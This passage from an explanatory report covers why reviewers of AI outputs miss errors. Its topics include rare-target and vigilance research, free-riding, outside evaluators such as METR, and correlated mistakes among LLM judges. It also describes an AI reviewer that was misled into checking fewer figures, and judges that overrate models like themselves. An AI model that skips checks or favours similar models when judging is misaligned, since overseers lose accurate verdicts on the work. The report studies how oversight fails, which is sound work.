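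The best evidence from a workplace comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 15 of the 50 inserted cancers (30%). Six of them later read only those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

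The two conditions also differed in that the radiologists knew the second session was an experiment. As Evans and colleagues point out, that seems unlikely to explain why they did better in that session, because they had more reason to try hard when they thought the patients were real. Free-riding is also an unlikely explanation, since only one radiologist interpreted each inserted case in the clinic.

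Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people were about as good at telling them from other objects, but required more evidence before reporting one. This threshold for reporting rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

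The threshold rose more when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much rarity affects them. Their task also differs, because a radiologist can see a tumour in the image, while a wrong revenue figure may look like a right one until somebody checks the accounts. The effect therefore seems most relevant to reviewers who read a draft for anything that looks odd.

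For those reviewers, particular kinds of mistake may be much rarer than mistakes in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Adding people does not reliably help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed slightly more. A majority vote makes things worse when most of the voters are wrong. Acting on a single reviewer's warning would avoid this problem but would also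 cause more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together, which did not help. The only remedy that raised detection was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it raised false alarms too.

Boredom may account for much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether people had been thinking about something else. People who rarely had a T to find reported more mind wandering on the displays that did contain one, and mind wandering predicted misses better than the rarity of the target did. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity still has some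 effect of its own. The study relies on people's own reports of mind wandering, and asking the question may have brought some people's attention back to the task.

### How attention fades during a shift

Vigilance research studies performance within a single long session. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. After more than 75 years, researchers still disagree on whether people get worse at seeing the signal, get more reluctant to report it, or sometimes stop looking.

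The laboratory result does not always hold in skilled work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. The share of cancers they found did not fall as they worked through up to 200 cases without a long break. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% by the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Unlike Mackworth's observers, these experts chose their own pace and breaks.

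Errors may increase late in very long shifts, however. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 10 trainee radiologists who worked for more than 10 hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies appeared in 2% of their reports from the last two hours of a shift and 1% of their earlier reports.

Because a break can restore vigilance, fading attention explains poor checking over an afternoon better than a decline that lasts for months. It could cause a lasting decline if the workload kept growing, or if each improvement in the AI made the work duller.

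### How to tell these causes from free-riding

A falling catch rate is compatible with all of these explanations, but they respond differently to changes in the reviewer's situation.

| Explanation | The other reviewers leave, but the workload per person stays the same | Errors become noticeably more common | The reviewer takes a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Checks more | Checks more | No change |
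| Too much trust in the AI | No change | Checks more | No change |
| Low-prevalence effect | No change | Misses fewer, with more false alarms | Little change |
| Fading vigilance | No change | Unclear | Misses fewer |

Removing the other reviewers is the most informative test, because only a free-rider was relying on them. The test works only if the error rate is above the break-even rate. Below that rate, a free-rider checks nothing even when alone, so a manager who saw no change in checking might wrongly rule out self-interest.

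Offering a reward for finding errors is a poor way to tell free-riding from boredom, since rewards also affect attention. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried different rewards, although how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward. Some theories treat fading vigilance as a choice, in which people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) describe these theories in *Advances in vigilance research* and cite experiments in which greater motivation slowed the decline. If these theories are right, a bored reviewer and a free-rider both respond to the effort and benefit of checking, but only the free-rider's decision depends on the other reviewers.

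### Which logs would expose a decline

Time spent on each output is the easiest measure to record but also the easiest to misread. In Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' study, experts cut their average time per case by a quarter, from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds, without missing more cancers. In Dewis and colleagues' experiment, people whose minds were wandering took slightly longer to decide that there was no target. A manager who looked only at time would have misjudged both groups. Approving a draft in less time than it takes to read is still a clear sign of skipping.

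The number of sources a reviewer opens is a more direct measure of checking. The AI reviewer that Lijo misled about the drafter's error rate looked up far fewer figures than it otherwise did, and a log of look-ups would have shown the drop. People seem to respond to rarity in a similar way. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects as targets become rarer. But a reviewer can open a source without comparing it with the draft.

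The number of faults found means little unless somebody also records how many real checks it took to find them. If a team found ten faults in its first 500 outputs and only two in its latest 500, the outputs may have improved, or the team may have done fewer real checks.

| Real checks in the latest 500 outputs | Faults found per check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4% | The AI has improved, or reviewers now look without noticing |
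| 100 | 2% | The AI is as unreliable as before, and reviewers check a fifth as often |

The seriousness of the faults also matters. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began including in it items they would previously have left out. Reviewers who did the same would start reporting awkward phrasing once wrong figures became scarce, so the number of faults reported per check would hold steady while the number of serious ones fell.

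A team cannot tell from any of these logs whether the AI has improved or the reviewers are looking at outputs without noticing errors. It can find out by seeding outputs with known errors, or by having a second person re-check a random sample of approved outputs. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the reviewers check only a fifth of all outputs, the errors that get through amount to 1.6% of all outputs. A careful re-check of 186 approved outputs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors. At £5 per output, the re-check would cost £930, and the team would not have to wait for a client to complain.

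## When many parties rely on one evaluator

The ten teams could agree to use one evaluator, so that everyone knows whose job it is to check the market report and waits for the verdict. Team leaders would then no longer have to tick the box in the hope that somebody else "would have noticed" a problem.

Relying on one evaluator can prevent free-riding. A sole checker has nobody else to rely on, so, like the one named reviewer in the volunteer's dilemma, it will check if it bears enough of the loss from a missed error. But many evaluators are outsiders who never use what they check. Their incentive to check depends on who pays them, what they lose by missing an error and whether anyone looks at their work.

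### What an outside evaluator has to lose

Suppose an outside evaluator charges £50 per report, which the ten teams split at £5 each. The evaluator loses nothing when a wrong figure misleads a team, and 99 times out of 100 its verdict will be "no errors found" whether or not it has read the report. It therefore has the same reason to skip the check as the teams had.

The teams could threaten to end the contract if they discover an error that the evaluator passed. Skipping one check saves the evaluator £50, and the chance that it loses the contract as a result is *q* times the share of missed errors that the teams trace. If they trace one in twenty, that chance is 0.05%, and skipping is profitable unless the contract is worth more than £50 / 0.0005, or £100,000, in future profit. With five years of weekly reports left, the evaluator would need a profit of about £385 per report on top of the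 £50 cost of checking.

| Teams sharing the evaluator | Missed errors that clients trace | Profit needed per report | Fee per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 20 | £385 | £43.50 |
| 10 | All | £19 | £6.90 |
| 100 | 1 in 20 | £385 | £4.35 |
| 100 | All | £19 | £0.69 |

Ten teams that trace few errors would be better off without the evaluator, since an unchecked report costs each only £20 on average. A hundred teams could easily afford the fee. An evaluator with many clients can therefore be easier to keep honest than one with few, but only if the clients would leave. That is doubtful if they have nowhere else to go. The threat of leaving also weakens as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, even a hundred teams would have to pay £39 each to avoid an average loss of £2.

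Paying inspectors more than the work costs is an old idea. Agarwal and colleagues trace it to the economics of law enforcement, where one proposal was to reward enforcers enough that colluding with offenders would be irrational.

Clients can reduce the fee by checking the evaluator. If the ten teams had someone re-check one report in ten, they would catch more of the errors the evaluator let through, and the total cost per team would fall from £43.50 to about £19. But each team would rather have another team do the re-checking, so the same dilemma arises on a smaller scale.

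The evaluator could instead promise to pay £100,000 for every missed error that a client traces. This promise costs a careful evaluator little, but it is only as good as the evaluator's ability to pay, so an insurer may have to stand behind it. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models a similar promise made by professional firms that use AI, such as a radiology group or a translation agency. The firm pledges to compensate clients if an AI error gets past its staff. A firm whose staff can still catch errors expects to pay out less often, so the pledge tells clients something about the staff. But if an insurer covers part of the pledge and charges good and bad firms the same premium, that part tells clients nothing. In Bauer's model, the most that a pledge can convey is proportional to

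firm's own capital + (1 + insurer's markup) × audit precision × insurer's capital

where audit precision is the chance that the insurer's inspection reveals how good the firm really is. With £1 million of its own, £10 million from the insurer and no markup, a firm gets to £4 million if the audit precision is 30%. If the insurer never inspects, the figure stays at £1 million however much cover the firm buys. Clients should therefore ask whether the insurer looked before they take comfort from the size of the policy. Bauer also notes that the insurer does not capture the value its audit has for clients, which suggests that insurers will inspect less than clients would want.

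### How shared mistakes add up

Even a careful evaluator misses some errors, and everyone who relies on it misses the same ones. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a given error 0.1% of the time. If they all rely on one evaluator that misses 10% of errors, all three will miss the same 10%.

Most groups of reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Let *s* be the share of reports on which the reviewers all use the same AI tool, so that they find or miss an error together, and let *m* be the share of errors that each of them misses. The chance that all *N* reviewers miss an error is

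*sm* + (1 − *s*)*m*^*N*

With *m* at 10% and *s* at one half, about 5% of errors get past all three reviewers, fifty times as many as would get past three independent ones.

| Reviewers (*N*) | All miss an error, if independent | All miss it, if they share a tool half the time | All miss it, if they share one evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% | 10% |
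| 10 | Almost never | 5% | 10% |

Increasing the number of reviewers from three to ten hardly helps if they share a tool. If three reviewers shared it on a tenth of the reports instead of half, their joint misses would fall to about 1.1%.

A second check is also worth less when reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of market reports are wrong and an unchecked report costs the company £1,000 on average. A first reviewer who catches 90% of errors saves £900 of that, and a second, independent reviewer saves another £90 for a £50 check. If the two use the same tool half the time, and so miss the same errors, the second saves only £45, which is less than the check costs. Dropping the second reviewer is then a sensible saving, and an employee who skips a check that would only repeat a colleague's is hardly free-riding.

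Blockchains can suffer from shared mistakes even when everybody checks. If most of Ethereum's participants re-ran transactions themselves but used the same program, a bug in that program could make them all accept the same invalid block. Mining pools that copy another pool's block template also copy its mistakes, and the March 2025 bug affected AntPool and several associated pools at once.

### How similar the mistakes of AI judges are

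Companies and researchers often use language models to judge the outputs of other models, sometimes with several models voting. Measurements so far suggest that the models on such a panel are not independent reviewers, even when they come from different developers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would have picked the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although neither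 company had announced a connection between the models.

Such agreement misleads anyone who uses one model to mark another's work. A judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

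Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favor models that resemble them. They adjusted their measure of similarity for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by both being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time by chance. If they actually match 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5, leaving aside refinements for different wrong answers and degrees of confidence. The reviewers who share a tool on half of the reports would get the same score.

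Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, and measured each model's similarity to each judge on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them more, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since the models most like a good judge tend to be good themselves. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

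Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend has continued, a company that switches to stronger AI reviewers will get fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will be common to all the reviewers. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the similarity, because when a key is wrong, good models that all give the right answer appear to make the same mistake.

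How much a panel gains from extra judges is the subject of Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The nine judges came from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the panel is worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)φ)

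independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Five of them were already worth about 2.0, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for nine independent ones. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel.

In the simple model of reviewers who sometimes share a tool, φ equals *s*. A correlation of 0.39 would mean that if three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, all three miss the same error about 4% of the time. That may be too high, because the simple model exaggerates how often a large group fails together. It predicts that all nine of Kohli's judges would be wrong on about 127 of the 1,000 questions. They were all wrong on 51, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent.

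Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and people often disagreed about these sentences. Some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on another task, choosing the better of two responses, so the result does not depend on the sentence questions alone.

Having a person review the questions on which the judges disagree works better than taking a majority vote. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If a company accepted only the unanimous answers and the person got all the others right, 2.9% of the final answers would be wrong, compared with 28% under majority voting. But the person would still have to review 68% of the questions.

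*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same contrast on legal questions. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote often went to a shared wrong answer even when a minority of the models were right.

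Shared mistakes can also hurt the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms filling the same job. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates for the job, but an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low gains little by applying to more firms. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) makes a similar point about AI agents that shop for people. The agents' mistakes leave prices undistorted only if each buyer is a small part of the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

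### Outside evaluators of frontier AI models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has become a shared evaluator for several of the companies that build them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models. OpenAI named METR as one of four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each has its own agreed scope, so all four would not necessarily look for the same problem.

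METR's access at Anthropic goes further than earlier outside reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides what falls into them.

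The leader of a team that skips the market report could trace its figures but chooses not to, whereas the public and governments, who depend on METR's verdict, can't inspect Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic says it gives evaluators access because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Without METR, most of these outsiders would have no check, so they aren't free-riding when they rely on it.

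They also have little means of checking METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't judge whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

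On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. A week later, White (2026) replied for the company, refusing to provide the unredacted report or the missing information and accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

A second evaluator with the same access could at least show whether someone else reading the evidence reaches the same conclusion. It would be less likely to share METR's blind spots if it chose its own methods and collected its own data. But results from different methods are hard to compare, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in remarks reported by EconoTimes.

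METR has little money at stake, whether it criticises Anthropic or misses a problem. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the October assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, and put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks. It could still lose its reputation if a missed problem comes to light, and its access if Anthropic tires of the arrangement.

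SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the second risk makes METR's authority worthless, because Anthropic can revoke it at will. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. This is some evidence against the charge that METR only approves, but weaker evidence of what METR would do if a finding threatened to stop a major release.

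Other evaluators may have more money at stake. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If an evaluator builds a business of that size around one client, falling out with that client could be costly. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. It has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators.

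An outside evaluation would do harm if it led others to drop checks they could have made themselves. For example, a customer might test a model less because METR has examined its developer, even though METR was asking how fast the developer's research was moving. Some people had come to think of METR as an auditor, so it wrote in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Anthropic says the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. A researcher could check whether anyone now relies on METR too much by comparing how much testing customers, governments and the developers' own staff did before and after October 2026. The Commons committee, at least, responded to METR's report by asking for more evidence.

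## What reviewers do when others also check

A comparison of testing before and after METR's October report would be hard to interpret, because the AI models and their uses would have changed in the meantime. A laboratory experiment can change one thing at a time. To show free-riding, it must give participants the same work on the same items, with the same share of errors, and vary only whether they think someone else is also checking.

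Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. People may loaf because they expect a partner to catch the errors (free-riding) or because nobody will know whose work was poor.

### Two people watching one machine

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) came close to this standard. Its 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated control room for a chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to cross-check an automated system that repeatedly diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. A full check meant opening two raw readings and comparing them with the diagnosis.

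Half of the participants worked alone. The researchers introduced each of the others to a partner who would watch the same system, and told them that only the pair's joint result would count. Partners could not see or talk to each other. Everyone had the same three tasks and the same automation. The participants had heard that the automation was imperfect, but it made no mistakes in 144 diagnoses.

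People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner checked 85, a quarter fewer. Over the 48 minutes, checking rose slightly among people working alone and fell slightly among those with a partner. Together, a pair checked 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person working alone.

Workload can't explain the gap, because both groups had the same amount to do. Fatigue and trust in the automation are also poor explanations, since both groups worked for the same length of time with equally reliable automation. But the participants had nothing to lose if an error got through. There were also no errors to find, so the experiment measured only how often people checked.

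Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included automation failures. People who monitored in pairs and expected only a team score made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so each pair together did no better than one person. People who monitored in pairs but expected individual feedback after the experiment performed about as well as people working alone, and each pair together found more failures than one person did.

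People with a partner therefore loafed only when no one would tell them how well they had done individually. This supports the premise that reviewers skip checks partly because a skipped check looks the same as a completed one.

### Inspecting after a robot or a colleague

In AI review, a machine often checks before a person does. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied this arrangement with 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the images and missed five in the last quarter.

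Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, and students working alone found 4.2. The evidence for a real difference is borderline, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of each board they searched or how long they took, so a manager who logged only time and coverage would not have noticed a difference. Both groups said they had put a lot of effort into the search. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot still looked over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

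This experiment did not hold the error rate fixed. For 240 images in a row, students with the robot had no unmarked defects to find, while those working alone had 72. People tend to miss rare targets even when working alone, and a long run of perfect marks would also give students good reason to trust the robot. A fairer comparison would give the students working alone images with equally few defects to find. The same difficulty arises whenever one reviewer follows another, because a good first check lowers *q* for the next reviewer.

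In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had sixty people search simulated mammograms for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. Only a tenth of the images contained an E. Some participants worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Cymek hid the first inspector's results.

There was no sign of loafing. Lone inspectors found 40% of the targets, first inspectors 50% and second inspectors 46%, and these differences were not statistically significant. The groups also spent similar amounts of time on each image. They differed only in what people believed about a colleague, so this is one of the cleanest tests of loafing available. With about 20 people in each group, however, it could have missed a modest effect.

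In a further experiment with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. When the marks stopped in the last quarter, the second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine targets, about the same as lone inspectors, who found 3.2. First inspectors may have taken longer because they knew that somebody would see their marks.

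Cymek also describes an earlier experiment with Manzey, in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw a highly reliable partner's results checked much less than people working alone and missed more defects, but those who could not see a partner's results did not check less. In another study, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not.

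Cymek suggests that a heavy workload may make people readier to leave checking to a partner. In the verifier's dilemma, other tasks raise *c* because every check takes time away from them. Workload would then encourage free-riding, rather than just being an alternative explanation for poor checking. But the people who checked fewer chemicals did not put more effort into the task that was theirs alone, which they might have done if they had been saving time for it.

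### Double-checks in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In an independent double-check, each nurse checks the drug, dose and other details separately. If the first nurse announces the dose and the second confirms it, the check is called "primed."

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a trial published in March 2026, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Pairs of nurses prepared medicines in two-hour simulations that contained planted errors. Each pair used both single checking and independent double checking, in random order. The nurses found 66.3% of errors with single checking and 77.7% with double checking. Double checking took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

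Double-checking helped only experienced nurses, who found 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with double-checks. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double-checks, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers measured loafing by comparing nurses' performance when checking alone with their performance as the first of two checkers. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone. That is consistent with free-riding, but they may also have deferred to a more senior partner or felt nervous in front of one. Cymek mentions interview studies in which hospital staff described deferring to authority, neglecting double-checks under time pressure, and feeling less responsible.

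An earlier simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), also found that double-checking caught more errors than single-checking, although nurses still missed many. The benefit is harder to establish outside simulations. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies, most of them observational, and found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates.

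One reason may be that few double-checks are independent in practice. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, cites observations in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Most were primed, and these did not significantly reduce errors. Independence matters in other work too. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) found, in an experiment with 198 people, that pairs who checked independently identified misrouted trains more accurately than pairs who checked together. Because everyone had a partner, the experiment shows how pairs should work, but not whether people put in less effort when someone else is also checking.

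A double-check that both nurses sign for but neither does properly is close to silent decline. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports observations of nurses in children's units and judges their primed checks "performative at best." The nurses said they were short of people and time and often knew the medicine and the patient well, reasons that had little to do with relying on one another. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today." This nurse thought *q* was too low to justify a check, and might have skipped it even with no colleague to rely on.

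### How much a second person adds

The experiments don't bear out the prediction of the volunteer's dilemma, in which a second reviewer makes it less likely that anybody checks because each relies too much on the other. The table shows what one person achieved alone, what two people achieved together, and, calculated from the first column, what two people working alone would have achieved between them if their lapses were unrelated.

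| Task and measure | One person alone | Two people together | Two lone workers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, diagnoses checked | 78% | 87% | 95% |
| Medicines, errors found | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Image search without a partner's marks, targets found | 40% | 71% | 64% |
| Image search with a partner's marks, targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 67% | 59% |

In the plant and among the nurses, a second person added about half of what an independent one would have added. Loafing may explain the shortfall in the plant. Among the nurses, some of the planted errors may have been hard for anyone to spot, so that both members of a pair missed them. In the image searches, a second person added as much as an independent one would have.

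The model may understate the value of a second reviewer. In the model, a lone reviewer checks everything if *c* is less than *qL*, which leaves a second reviewer nothing to add. But the lone workers in these experiments missed a good deal, so even a half-hearted partner can be useful.

Studies of pairs also provide little evidence about larger groups such as the ten teams. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three would then do better than one person, but large enough crews would do worse. An experiment with ten reviewers could test whether people keep getting less reliable as groups grow.

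### Peer review with AI-written reports

Scientific conferences routinely assign several referees to each paper. No one varied the number of referees in the cases below, so these cases can show that checks failed but not that referees relied on one another.

*Flow-by-Flow* cites two estimates of how common invented references are in accepted papers. About 5% of the papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. This is well above Ansari's count of about 1% for NeurIPS alone, perhaps because it counts references that are only likely to be false. Both figures leave out rejected papers, so if referees rejected many papers after finding invented references, they checked better than either figure suggests.

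The second estimate is that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, or nearly four per paper. At 21%, AI alone would have written about 16,000 of those reviews. If these were spread at random, about 61% of papers with four reviews would have received at least one, but 97% would still have had at least two reviews that people helped write.

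An AI-written review does not prove that the referee skipped the paper. Some referees may read carefully and have an AI write up their notes, while others write superficial reviews themselves. *Buying the Right to Monitor* cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which reviewers who used AI participated less in the later exchange with authors. They may have had less to say because they had not read the paper closely, or they may have been short of time, which could explain both the AI use and the lower participation.

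*Buying the Right to Monitor* also models how better AI could weaken refereeing. An invited referee can decline, accept and read the paper, or accept and submit an AI-written report. Accepting takes some effort even if the referee does not read the paper. A convincing report improves the referee's standing, and an AI-written report brings part of that benefit, depending on how convincing it looks.

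Suppose a referee values the trouble of accepting a review at £40 and the reward for a fully convincing report at £100. The effort of reading the paper is spread evenly across potential referees, from nothing to the equivalent of £100. At first, only people whose reading effort is below £60 accept, and all of them read the paper. Once an AI report is 40% as convincing as a real one, submitting it is worth £40, which covers the trouble of accepting, so everybody accepts.

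| How convincing an AI report looks | Potential referees who accept | Accepting referees who read the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% |
| 70% | 100% | 30% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |

At the 40% threshold, the average falls because people who used to decline now accept and submit AI reports. Everyone who used to read the papers still does. An editor would see more willing referees but get less information per report. Beyond the threshold, the effort of reading outweighs the reward it adds in a growing number of cases, and careful referees begin to give up reading.

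If the model is right, journals' records should show reviewers accepting more invitations as the quality of reports falls, with the worst reports coming mostly from people who would once have declined. But the model is purely theoretical, and its referees care only about how their own reports look. They would behave the same way if each paper had a single referee, so free-riding does not cause the collapse it predicts.

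Liu and colleagues put more weight on workload. In their model, a referee can either assess a paper carefully or judge it by superficial signs of quality. The shortcut is tempting when

time saved per paper × number of papers > value the referee places on careful judgment + any extra cost of the shortcut

Suppose a referee values careful judgment at 15 hours of their time, and the shortcut saves three hours per paper with no other downside. With four papers, the shortcut would save only 12 hours, so the referee reads them carefully. With six, it would save 18 hours, so the referee takes it. This result assumes that the value of careful judgment stays at 15 hours however many papers the referee has. If each additional paper read carefully brought as much satisfaction as the one before, a longer list would not make the shortcut more tempting.

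Superficial reviewing can then add to the workload that encourages it. If it rewards papers written mainly to get accepted, authors write more of them, and if these are quick to produce, the number of submissions grows. Under some conditions, the model has two stable outcomes, mostly careful reviewing and mostly superficial reviewing. Hiring more referees for a year could permanently move a conference from mostly superficial to mostly careful reviewing, but the effect of a smaller effort would fade. The numbers are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues do not offer the model as a forecast for any particular conference.

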